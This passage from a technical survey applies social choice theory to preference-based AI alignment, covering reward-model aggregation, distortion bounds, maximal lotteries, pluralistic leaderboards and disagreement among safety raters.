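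$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

The left side is the sum of the win rates the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the actual sum. An option's predicted sum rises with its score, so an option with a higher actual sum must have a higher score.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford did so in 1957. All of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009.

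*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to language models. It examined "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but is not given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. In one dataset, some raters had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. A reward model trained on both sets of choices scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into misbehaving. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness choices did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness.

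The Borda count favours replies that do fairly well against most alternatives. One of its well-known weaknesses is that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the four voters who rank the options A, B, C pretend to prefer B to A, B wins instead of C, their least favourite.

It is also sensitive to duplicates. If we add a reply to the example that merely rewords C, and raters split evenly between the two versions, B wins 54% of its comparisons on average and C 53%, so B takes the lead although no rater has changed their mind. Language models produce rewordings constantly. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but it requires a definition of "close".

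Real reward models only approximate the Borda count, because one network scores every reply to every prompt, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that in a simple version of such a model, the fitted scores can rank one reply above another even when every rater prefers the second. Many developers also reduce several raters' choices to a majority label before training. That replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote, regardless of the margin.

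### What noisy choices reveal about strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Trained on their choices, the assistant learns to leave it out. This spares the majority a small annoyance but leaves poorer students without information they need to work out how to afford college.

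Suppose that reply A has a utility of 0.6 and reply B has a utility of 0.5 for 60% of users, while for the other 40% A has a utility of 0 and B has a utility of 1. The average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B. But if users always choose the reply that is better for them, A wins 60% of the comparisons.

People are rarely that consistent. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own and chooses A over B with probability

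$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(A) - u_i(B))\big).$$

They call $\beta$ the temperature and assume that it is the same for everyone. A higher $\beta$ means less noise.

| $\beta$ | Chance that one of the 60% chooses A | Chance that one of the 40% chooses A | A's share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 5 | 62% | 1% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% | 53% |
| no noise | 100% | 0% | 60% |

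A loses its majority once $\beta$ falls below about 16. The 60% see little difference between the replies, so many of them choose B. The 40% have much more at stake and seldom choose A by accident. The noise in people's choices therefore carries information about how strongly they prefer one reply, because people who care less choose more randomly.

The win rate only partly reflects how much each person has at stake, though. Each of the 40% has ten times as much at stake as each of the 60%, so ideally each would move the win rate away from 50% by ten times as much. At a $\beta$ of 1 they move it 9 times as much, at 5 only 4 times, and at 20 only 1.3 times. The ratio falls because, as $\beta$ rises, people with a strong preference for B soon choose it almost every time, and that rate can't exceed 100%.

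Sometimes this does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every reply, the fitted scores generally rank replies by average utility. But they prove that if people always choose the reply with the higher utility for them, no method can guarantee this ranking, even with unlimited comparisons.

### Distortion, and the loss that no rule can avoid

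If a rule can't be sure of finding the best reply, we can at least ask how bad its choice could be. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this for elections in 2006, and Gölz and colleagues adapted it to language models:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{worst case of}\;\; \frac{\text{average utility of the best reply}}{\text{average utility that the rule delivers}}.$$

The worst case covers every population with utilities between 0 and 1. The definition assumes the rule has unlimited comparisons, so it reflects the information that comparisons lack and excludes errors from small samples.

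In the example with a $\beta$ of 20, a rule that follows the majority achieves 0.36 when 0.70 was possible, a ratio of 1.9. Without noise, the distortion of majority rule can be arbitrarily large. If 51% of people value A at 0.01 and B at nothing, while 49% value B at 1 and A at nothing, B is 96 times better than A on average but still loses. The ratio grows as the value the majority places on A approaches zero.

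Noise limits the damage, but it doesn't remove it. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

The bound is 1.08 at a $\beta$ of 1, about 2.5 at 5, and 10 at 20. To estimate a realistic $\beta$, they suggest that a person might choose a worthless reply over a perfect one 1% of the time, which gives a $\beta$ of about 4.6 and a bound of 2.34.

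The proof uses a population in which every pair of replies ties. In this example, $\beta$ is 5 and the list of replies is long. For 2.5% of people, one special reply has a utility of 1 and the rest have 0. For everyone else, the special reply has a utility of 0 and each of the others has 0.01. These people barely care, so they choose against the special reply only 51.2% of the time, and the minority that almost always chooses it brings its win rate up to 50%. The data look the same whichever reply is special, so the rule can only pick at random. With a long list, it will nearly always pick one of the other replies, which give an average utility of about 0.01 instead of 0.025.

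The formula divides the slope of the curve $\sigma$ where people are almost indifferent by the curve's average slope from there up to the strongest possible preference. When $\beta$ is 5, a mild preference moves the win rate about 2.5 times as much per unit of utility as the strongest preference does.

The argument that the bound holds for all rules assumes that each person gives only one comparison. With more comparisons per person, the bound still applies to many sensible rules, including the Borda count, but a rule that tracks who gave which answers might do better. Halpern and colleagues report that if utility depends in a simple way on known features of the replies, two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences are distributed. The time a rater takes to decide may also give some information about how strong their preference is.

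The Borda count's distortion can be about twice that of the best possible rule. Gölz and colleagues showed that it is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and never more than the square of the formula above. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) then proved an upper bound of twice the formula, which is tighter when $\beta$ is above about 3.8. At a $\beta$ of 5, this limits the Borda count's distortion to at most 5.1. The Copeland rule has the same upper bound. Plurality, which counts only first choices, does far worse because its distortion grows exponentially in $\beta$ when there are enough options.

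These bounds also apply to leaderboards, since sites like Arena fit the same kind of model. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked language model could be about $\beta$ times less useful to the average user than another model on the list. Some uneven ways of pairing models could widen the gap, and they note that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

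One rule does achieve the lowest possible distortion. Kreweras introduced it and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984 under the name of maximal lotteries. Let $M(x, y) = P(x \succ y) - P(y \succ x)$ be the margin by which raters prefer $x$ to $y$. A lottery picks each option $x$ with some probability $p(x)$, and it is maximal if

$$\sum_x p(x)\, M(x, y) \geq 0 \quad \text{for every option } y.$$

No other option or lottery beats the maximal lottery by majority on average. If one option beats each of the others, the maximal lottery always picks that option.

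In the example with 23 voters, no option beats both of the others. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. Against A, B loses by one vote and C wins by seven. The lottery picks B seven times as often as C, so its average margin against A is zero. Its average margins against B and C are also zero. C, the Borda winner, is the least likely choice, and adding an exact copy of C would only split C's 1/11 probability between the two.

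Maximal lotteries do better than the Borda count because they at least tie with the best reply on average. A Borda winner can lose to the best reply and make up for it by beating weak ones, much as C loses to B but beats A easily. By the argument about slopes, a reply that ties with the best one can't be more than about 2.5 times worse when $\beta$ is 5.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) turned this idea into a training method. The developer trains a network to predict which of two replies people would prefer, rather than to give each reply a score. The language model then learns to write replies that win against an opponent, often a version of itself. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing its strategy. For one prompt, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery. In one of the paper's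 examples, three groups of people favour three different answers. The equilibrium gives each answer about a third of the time, whereas a model trained on a single set of scores would always give the same one.

Random answers are a drawback where users need consistency. Maximal lotteries also don't account for the intensity of preferences. With only two replies, a maximal lottery picks the reply that the majority prefers, so in the earlier example with a $\beta$ of 20 it always picks A, as the Borda count does.

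### Training with a limit on drift

Training limits how far a model can drift from its starting point (the reference model), so Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best model within the same limit. Nash learning keeps its optimal distortion bound under any such limit, whereas the distortion of standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can grow exponentially in $\beta$.

A small version of their example shows how this happens. Let $\beta$ be 5. For 97% of people, reply C is worth 1, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0. For the other 3%, B is worth 1 and A and C are worth 0. Nearly all the comparisons are against C, which almost always wins. B wins 3.6% of its comparisons with C, mostly because of the 3% who prefer it, while A wins 3.2%. The fitted scores therefore put B above A, although A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons.

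If the reference model almost never writes C, and the limit on drift keeps C rare, training leads the model to write B rather than A, even though B has an average utility of 0.03 and A has 0.19.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the replies that people compare and the replies that the reference model writes. They find that when the two match, the standard method, with a cap on extreme rewards, has a distortion proportional to $\beta$, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The exponential loss is therefore mostly an argument for collecting comparisons on the reference model's own replies, and only a weak argument against the standard method.

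### Comparing one person's utility with another's

So far we have averaged utilities across people, but we probably can't learn how to do that from their choices. A choice depends on $\beta$ multiplied by the difference in utility, so comparisons can't separate the two. Someone with a $\beta$ of 50 and a difference of 0.1 chooses exactly like someone with a $\beta$ of 5 and a difference of 1.

Suppose the 60% in the earlier example have a $\beta$ of 50 because they read carefully, while the other 40% have a $\beta$ of 5. A then wins 60% of comparisons, although the 60% have no more at stake than before. Assuming a common $\beta$ means interpreting inconsistent choices as weak preferences, so people who rate in a hurry or in a second language may have less influence than they should.

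Asking for scores would avoid this problem but bring back the problem that people use rating scales differently. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle how to compare people either. A person's choices between gambles determine their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, so somebody still has to decide how one person's unit compares with another's. One natural choice is to set each person's best reply to 1 and worst to 0, which assumes that everyone cares equally about the question.

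It isn't obvious that the intensity of a preference should count so heavily. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging helps the student who needs a grant, but it would also help a fanatic who cares intensely about what other people are allowed to read.

### Ordinary data, and people below the average

The guaranteed distortion of 2.5 is for the worst possible population, and distortion in real populations may be much lower. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this with the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and simulated one noise-free choice per person, a setting in which the theory gives no guarantee. They measured distortion within six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined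 by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group, so even that group got about 78% of what the best single mix of coffees for it would have provided. This is reassuring about worst cases, although people probably have milder preferences about coffee than about abortion.

In the same experiment, however, serving the four coffees at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, which was better than the result from Nash learning. Learning one policy for everybody had raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several of the groups. A method that used each person's group membership and could serve different people different mixes reduced the distortion to 1.08, but this isn't possible when everyone has to get the same reply.

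A high average is compatible with a few people doing very badly, and better data would not remove this problem. If a change raises utility by 0.04 for 97% of users and lowers it from 1 to 0 for the other 3%, the average rises by almost 0.009. A committed utilitarian will accept the change. Gölz and colleagues, who built their theory around the average, call a high average necessary but not sufficient. Anyone who thinks the 3% have a legitimate complaint needs a rule that guarantees something to groups as well as to the population as a whole.

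## Ratings as votes: giving each large group its share

In a presidential election, 51% of the voters can choose the winner. Most people would call a parliamentary election unfair if the same 51% filled every seat. A parliament has many seats, so a party with 30% of the vote has a claim to some of them, even if its candidates would lose every head-to-head contest.

The top of a leaderboard also has several places. Someone choosing a model may try the first three or four and keep the one they like best, so they need only one of them to suit them. On this view, a rating is a vote, and a large group of users who want the same thing should find a model that offers it near the top, whatever the average user thinks.

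Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019) explain the idea with an economic analogy in *Group Fairness in Committee Selection*. Suppose $n$ voters have a dollar each and must fill $k$ places, which cost $n/k$ dollars apiece. Any $n/k$ voters can together afford one place. If they all prefer some rejected option to everything on the final list, they would do better to take their money back and buy it, so they have a fair complaint. It doesn't matter what else these voters have in common, so nobody has to decide in advance whether to divide people by age, politics or nationality. This is useful because people may share a preference that a census doesn't record, such as liking short answers.

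### Two populations with the same win rates

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, constructed two populations of users who judge six models, A to F.

| Population | Share of users | Models, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Polarised | 60% | ABCDEF |
| Polarised | 40% | FEDCBA |
| Mixed | 10% each | ABCFDE, CBDFEA, CDAFBE, AEBFDC, BEDFAC, ADEFCB, ADEFBC, BCEFAD, BCEFDA, ACDFEB |

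In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the time against any later one. A Bradley–Terry model and the Borda count therefore both rank the models from A to F in each population, and a maximal lottery always picks A. Any rule that uses only the win rates must treat the two populations the same way.

Now suppose each user tries the top three models. In the mixed population, A is the favourite of 50% of users, B of 30% and C of 20%, so everyone finds their favourite. In the polarised population, 40% of users get the three models they like least.

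Asking every user to compare F with A, and then F with B, would distinguish the polarised population from the mixed one. In both populations, F gets 40% of the votes in each comparison. But in the polarised population the same 40% of users choose F both times, while in the mixed population nobody does. Pooling the votes loses this information because it discards who cast each vote.

### Local stability

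To say when a list neglects a group, Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard from research on electing committees. A set $W$ of $k$ models is locally stable if, for every model $a$ outside it,

$$P(a \succ W) \leq \frac{1}{k},$$

where $P(a \succ W)$ is the share of users who prefer $a$ to every model in $W$. A ranking is locally stable if its top $k$ models form a locally stable set for every $k$.

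In the polarised population, 40% of users prefer F to both A and B, which is within the 50% limit for a top two. The limit falls to 33% for a top three, 25% for a top four and 20% for a top five, and the Bradley–Terry ranking breaks all three of these limits. Moving F up to third makes the ranking locally stable, because every user's favourite is then in the top three.

Local stability protects only groups that are large enough and agree on a particular model. In a top ten, a group needs more than 10% of users. If 40% of users dislike the whole list but each prefers a different alternative, the list can still be locally stable.

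Sometimes every possible set leaves a group with a complaint. Cheng and colleagues give an example with six voters, three places and two trios of options. Three voters prefer P, Q and R to the other options, but rank them PQR, QRP and RPQ respectively. The other three voters do the same with X, Y and Z. Any set of three options must include at most one option from one of the trios. If that option is P, two of the six voters prefer R to everything in the set.

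That is exactly a third of the voters, which Cheng and colleagues already count as too many. *Approximately Stable Committee Selection* (Jiang, Munagala and Wang, 2019) gives worse cases, in which every set has some outside option that close to $2/k$ of the voters prefer to it. Researchers therefore measure how far a set is from stability by its stability ratio $\gamma$, the smallest number for which no more than $\gamma/k$ of users prefer any one outsider to the whole set. A ratio of 1 or less means the set is stable. In the polarised population, the Bradley–Terry top three has a ratio of 1.2 and the top five a ratio of 2.

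### How the algorithm works

Cheng and colleagues proved that a stable lottery always exists if we choose the set at random. In a stable lottery over sets of size $k$, fewer than $1/k$ of voters, on average over the draws, prefer any given option to every option in the set. In their example, we could toss a coin to decide which trio supplies two options and which supplies one, then draw the options at random from each trio. On average, 11% of voters would then prefer any given option to every option in the set.

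A leaderboard has to publish one list, though. Haghtalab and colleagues adapt a procedure by Jiang and colleagues that turns lotteries into a single set:

1. Take half of the $k$ places, and find an approximately stable lottery over sets of that size.
2. For each set that the lottery can draw, estimate how many users it serves. It serves a user if its best model is, for that user, at least as good as the best model in a randomly drawn set at least a quarter of the time.
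3. Keep the set that leaves the fewest users unserved.
4. Repeat with only the unserved users and half as many places as before, until the places run out.

Step 3 can always find a set that leaves at most a quarter of users unserved. For any one user, a randomly drawn set has at most a 25% chance of failing to serve them. Random sets therefore leave at most a quarter of users unserved on average, and the best set does at least as well as the average. Each round halves the number of places but leaves at most a quarter of the users, so the number of places per remaining user grows.

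Served users can still prefer an outsider to the set that serves them, but only if the outsider beats at least a quarter of the lottery's sets for them. In the first round the sets have $k/2$ places, so on average fewer than $2/k$ of users prefer the outsider to the drawn set. It follows that fewer than $8/k$ of users can prefer it at least a quarter of the time. The next round has a quarter of the users and half the places, which gives $4/k$, and so on:

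$$\frac{8}{k} + \frac{4}{k} + \frac{2}{k} + \cdots = \frac{16}{k}.$$

The stability ratio is therefore at most 16, or slightly more when the algorithm estimates everything from samples. To produce a ranking, Haghtalab and colleagues run the procedure for sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on models, and list each set's new models below the earlier ones. The top $k$ models then always include one of these sets with at least $k/4$ models, which raises the bound to about 64.

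These constants are too loose to be of much use. A bound of $16/k$ is above 100% for any set of fewer than 16 models, and the bound for rankings is empty until the list passes 64. Mathematicians have proved much better bounds for sets. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, showed that five options are always enough to prevent a majority from preferring any one outsider to all of them. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026) gives a short proof that some set of at most $k$ options keeps the share who prefer any outsider to

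$$1 - \frac{k-1}{k^{k/(k-1)}}$$

or less, which is 46.5% for five options and 30% for ten. For large sets, the best known bound is about $4.91/k$, according to *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs* (2026). These are proofs that good sets exist when we know everyone's full ranking. Finding one from a few comparisons per user is harder.

### Tests on simulated users

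The algorithm chooses which models each user compares, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run it on existing votes. They simulated users from a public release of LMArena votes, using the 20 models that scored highest overall. They treated each of the 20 largest prompt categories as a group of users, sized in proportion to its share of the votes. Each user's ranking varied around the Bradley–Terry ranking for their category, and a parameter $\phi$ set how much. When $\phi$ is 0, everyone in a group has the same ranking, and when it is 1, the rankings are random.

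The overall Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability in the top four and top five when $\phi$ was 0.1, and in the top five when $\phi$ was 0.5. The ranking was stable when $\phi$ was 0.9, because users were too scattered to form large groups. The new ranking method was stable at every length and every value of $\phi$. So was a simpler method that adds one model at a time, which has no comparable proof but performed slightly better. In one run with $\phi$ at 0.5, the new method sampled 39,080 users, who made a median of 24 comparisons each and a maximum of 95. The simpler method sampled 74,150 users, who made a median of 5 and a maximum of 45.

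The Bradley–Terry failures look less serious when examined in detail. The typical favourite in both of the two largest groups, with 17% and 13% of users, is an early preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is sixth in the overall ranking. Together the groups make up 30% of users, above the limits for a top four and a top five but below the limit for a top three. However, the model ranked first is the finished version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which probably suits these users nearly as well. Under local stability, a slight preference for an older version counts the same as the polarised group's dislike of every model on offer.

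### Robust lotteries

The people who vote may also differ from the people who later use the models. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a small change in the mix of raters can completely change a maximal lottery.

In one example, English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 2, Model 2 to Model 3, and Model 1 to Model 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers agree about the first two pairs but prefer Model 3 to Model 1 by the same margin. If 51% of the raters are English speakers, the maximal lottery always picks Model 1. If 49% are, it picks Model 1 and Model 3 about half the time each, even though English speakers like Model 3 least.

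A robust lottery is the choice of probabilities $p$ that does best in the worst case:

$$\max_p \; \min_w \; \min_y \; \sum_x p(x)\, M_w(x, y).$$

Here $M_w(x, y)$ is the margin by which raters prefer $x$ to $y$ when the groups have shares $w$. The shares can be any that result from moving at most a fraction $\rho$ of the total between groups. At $\rho = 0$ the method is an ordinary maximal lottery, and at $\rho = 1$ it protects whichever group does worst. In the example with $\rho = 1$, the lottery picks Model 1 two thirds of the time and Model 2 one third. It wins at least 40% of comparisons with any rival in either language, whereas always picking Model 1 would win only 20% against Model 3 among Spanish speakers.

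Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 37,109 LMArena votes on 23 models, grouped by the language of the prompt: 26,172 English, 4,842 Polish, 3,530 Russian and 2,565 Chinese. The ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. With $\rho$ at 1, the robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, raising $\rho$ improved the win rate in the worst-served group and modestly lowered it in the best-served ones. The gap between win rates on the fitted votes and the held-back votes also shrank, from about 6 percentage points to about 2.

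Some of the evidence that languages disagree is thin, and less convincing than the results on held-back votes. For the five most disputed pairs of models, two randomly drawn votes had a 42% to 47% chance of coming from languages with opposite majorities. But the most disputed pair had only 54 English votes and 32 in the other three languages combined, and among 253 pairs, a few would look divided by chance.

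Robust lotteries need only one comparison per person, but they also need a record of each person's group. Without group labels, a robust lottery would pick A every time for the polarised population. Robust lotteries also don't give groups shares in proportion to their size. At $\rho = 1$, the Chinese votes can determine the result as easily as the English votes, which are ten times as numerous. Sampling error alone would justify a $\rho$ of only about 0.025 for this dataset, by the paper's formula. Choosing a larger $\rho$ therefore means either expecting the mix of users to change or deciding to protect small groups.

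### Portfolios, and the role of language

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, propose publishing several rankings instead of one. They used 89,193 LMArena votes that picked a winner, plus 19,375 ties, across 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted 389 Bradley–Terry rankings, one to all the votes and the rest to groups of votes defined by language, language family, task or a combination of these. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning. A greedy algorithm then builds a portfolio by repeatedly adding the ranking that covers the most votes not yet covered.

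Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, at a threshold where the single overall ranking covered 21%. Chance could produce a similar figure, so this is not strong evidence for five types of user. A ranking in random order, with gaps between scores so large that it predicts every vote with near certainty, will cover half of the votes. Five such rankings, drawn independently, will cover $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 97%.

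Rankings fitted to small groups tend to be overconfident in this way, and some of these groups had as few as 50 votes for 52 models. At every threshold above 50%, the greedy portfolio contained no ranking fitted specifically to English votes, although English was the most common language. It relied on rankings fitted to groups such as Arabic speakers asking about code. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings, so the 96% doesn't show how well the portfolio would cover new votes.

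They also chose portfolios of models, using each vote to estimate how the voter would judge other models. Six models chosen by the greedy method covered 61% of votes, while the top six models overall covered 21%. A third method, based on integer programming, reached 39%. These figures are hard to compare because Gemini 2.5 Pro on its own covers 16% of votes in one list and 11% in another.

Their finding about language is more plausible. Rankings fitted to one language or language family predicted that group's votes much more sharply than the overall ranking did, while rankings fitted to one task were hardly better than the overall one. Overfitting probably exaggerates the difference, but the robust lotteries' results on held-back votes also suggest that language matters. If so, the prompt categories that Haghtalab and colleagues used to simulate groups may represent real groups poorly.

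However, Polish and English speakers may rank models differently even if they want the same things from a reply. They read different replies, and a model may write worse in Polish than in English. Polish speakers would then need a separate leaderboard because the models perform differently for them.

### From a fair ranking to a decision

Local stability requires several comparisons from the same person, and the public LMArena data does not identify voters. More anonymous votes would not help, as the polarised and mixed populations show. A site would have to recognise returning users and persuade them to make perhaps dozens of comparisons. The users who agreed might not be typical.

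The algorithm also assumes that each user has one fixed ranking. But a user may prefer one model for code and another for stories, and the quality of a model's replies can vary from day to day. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating the task as part of the user's type, so that a person counts as one user when writing code and another when writing stories. This is reasonable, but all the comparisons used for a ranking must then involve the same kind of task, which makes them harder to collect.

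Even with perfect data, local stability guarantees a large group only one model it likes. When ten models are chosen, a group with 50% of users gets the same guarantee as a group with 11%. A stronger standard, proportionality for solid coalitions, would give larger groups more places. But Haghtalab and colleagues proved that no algorithm can reliably check whether a set of $k$ models meets this standard by asking each user to rank only $k$ models.

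A model's place in a fair ranking also means something different from its place in an ordinary one. In the polarised population, the order A, B, F, C, D, E is locally stable even though F loses 60% of its comparisons with each of C, D and E, so F's third place does not mean it is third best.

Local stability barely constrains first place. When $k$ is 1, the limit is 100% of users, so any model is acceptable. The order F, A, B, C, D, E is also locally stable, even though 60% of users like F least. This does little harm if people can try several models, but a company that can offer only one still has to decide which customers to disappoint.

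## Keeping disagreement instead of averaging it away

Suppose ten people judge a joke about a religious festival, and four of them find it offensive. Deciding whether to publish the joke on a website requires one verdict, but a dataset can hold all ten answers and a record of who gave each one.

Researchers who want datasets to preserve disagreement call their approach perspectivism. Wu and Bodhwani describe it as rejecting the assumption that every subjective item has one correct label. One argument for it is that averaging is irreversible. Anyone who has the ten ratings, rather than only the label "not offensive", can still compute a mean, take a majority, look at the least satisfied rater, or reweight the raters if the model later serves a different population.

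The raters' identities are worth keeping too. Without them, researchers can't tell the polarised population from the mixed one. If only three raters in ten recognise a coded slur, researchers also need to know who the raters are to find out what those three have in common. But such records can put raters at risk. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) set recruitment quotas only for men and women, because collecting information about non-binary gender is unsafe for raters in many countries.

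Many perspectivists also make the stronger claim that raters disagree largely because they see things differently. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, treat differences between raters as diversity and deliberately avoid calling them bias. But raters also misread replies, press the wrong key and lose concentration. If such mistakes explain most of their disagreement, keeping every rating mainly preserves those mistakes, and it would be better to weight raters by reliability and look for the correct answer.

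### Telling a difference of view from an error

The most direct test is to have the same person rate the same item twice. As Wu and Bodhwani note, repeated observations separate disagreement between people from change within one person. For a yes-or-no question the arithmetic is simple. Let $q_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ calls an item unsafe on any given occasion, and let $\bar q$ be the average of these probabilities. Two raters drawn at random give different answers with probability $2\bar q(1-\bar q)$. A single rater who answers twice gives different answers with probability

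$$\text{average of } 2q_i(1-q_i) \;=\; 2\bar q(1-\bar q) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q).$$

The gap between how often two raters disagree and how often raters contradict themselves is twice the variance of the raters' probabilities of answering "unsafe", so it measures how much the raters really differ. If 40% of ratings are "unsafe", two different raters disagree 48% of the time. If raters also contradict themselves 48% of the time, they are interchangeable and all the disagreement is noise. If they contradict themselves 12% of the time, a quarter of the disagreement is noise. If they never contradict themselves, all of it comes from stable differences between raters.

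Asking raters to judge the same item twice can expose careless rating, but consistent raters can still be wrong. Raters who don't know a coded slur, for example, will call it harmless every time. Raters may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes their opinions look firmer than they are.

DICES and D3CODE, two large collections of safety and offensiveness ratings, can't be used for this test because each person rated an item only once. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier estimate that, on average, more than a third of raters disagreed with a verdict that a comment was "toxic", meaning rude or hateful, even after a correction for noise.

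For the more detailed part of DICES, Aroyo and colleagues took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They had 123 people in the United States rate every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. They counted a rater as judging a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any of the questions.

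They then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Speed is good evidence of carelessness because it doesn't depend on the rater's opinions. Identical labels are weaker evidence, since someone who thinks very little speech is dangerous might give them honestly. The other 104 raters called conversations safe just over 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure.

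In-house safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of them. The experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" on 30% of the conversations, while the reverse happened on only 4%. Random rating errors can hardly explain this, because they mostly cancel out over 104 raters. The experts may have noticed dangers that the public missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard. Requiring less than half of the raters to say "unsafe" before flagging a conversation would have caught some of the 30%, but would probably also have flagged more conversations that the experts considered safe.

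Aroyo and colleagues themselves say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and badly designed tasks.

### How much disagreement follows group lines

If people's backgrounds explain their ratings, two people from the same group should agree more often than two people from different groups. Davani and colleagues tested this by asking 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found 4,554 social media comments in English. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from each of eight regions rated every comment. Participants then filled in a questionnaire about their moral values, and the researchers used the answers to sort them into six further groups.

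The table gives some of the results, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Group of raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| China and its neighbours | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Most cohesive moral group | 0.18 | 0.12 | 1.46 |
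| Least cohesive moral group | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically clear but small. Living in the same region raises agreement only slightly from a very low level, so most of the disagreement is within regions. Agreement on ordinary comments would probably be higher, since Davani and colleagues chose half of their comments because earlier raters had tended to disagree about them.

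They also compared the regions' majority verdicts. Comments that mention gender, sexual orientation or religion divided the regions most. The standard deviation of the eight verdicts averaged 0.47 for these comments, compared with 0.41 for comments chosen because they had split earlier raters. However, if each verdict counts as a yes or no, deciding all eight by coin toss would give an average standard deviation of about 0.46. Because a region's verdict can rest on as few as three raters, chance could account for much of the apparent disagreement between cultures.

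More narrowly defined groups are even harder to assess. In DICES, Latino raters agreed with one another most by one measure, while White raters did by two others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of safety ratings, shows how little one can learn about small groups. It estimates the extra effect of being both Indigenous and of a gender recorded as "other" at −0.07, with an interval from −2.00 to 1.76, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction.

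Another approach is to test how well group membership predicts a person's ratings. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. They trained models to predict how a particular person would rate a comment not in the training data.

| What the program knows about the rater | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
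| Groups, such as gender, race, age and politics | 0.81 |
| Groups and the person's own past ratings | 0.61 |

Knowing a rater's group accounts for under a third of the total improvement, and the rest comes from knowing the individual. This is also some of the best evidence that disagreement is more than noise, because no program can learn to predict random slips. Individual raters must be consistent in some way from one comment to the next.

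A rater's stable tendencies need not reflect a moral outlook. Some people may be more lenient, or use the top of the scale less. Gordon and colleagues mention an earlier finding that just shifting the predictions up or down for each rater makes them far more accurate.

These results don't show what percentage of the variation groups explain, but they suggest it is modest. Replacing individual ratings with group averages would therefore hide most of the disagreement that perspectivists want to keep.

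### Jury learning

Gordon and colleagues built their program so that whoever runs a toxicity filter could decide whose judgements it follows. At the time, developers usually trained such filters on the majority label. Jury learning works differently:

1. The developer trains a network to predict each rater's score for a comment from the text, the rater's groups and a learned profile of the individual. The design resembles a film recommendation system.
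2. The person running the filter fills a jury, typically of twelve, by describing who should sit in each seat. One seat might go to any conservative, another to a Black woman.
3. The program draws raters from the dataset who fit the descriptions, predicts their scores and averages them.
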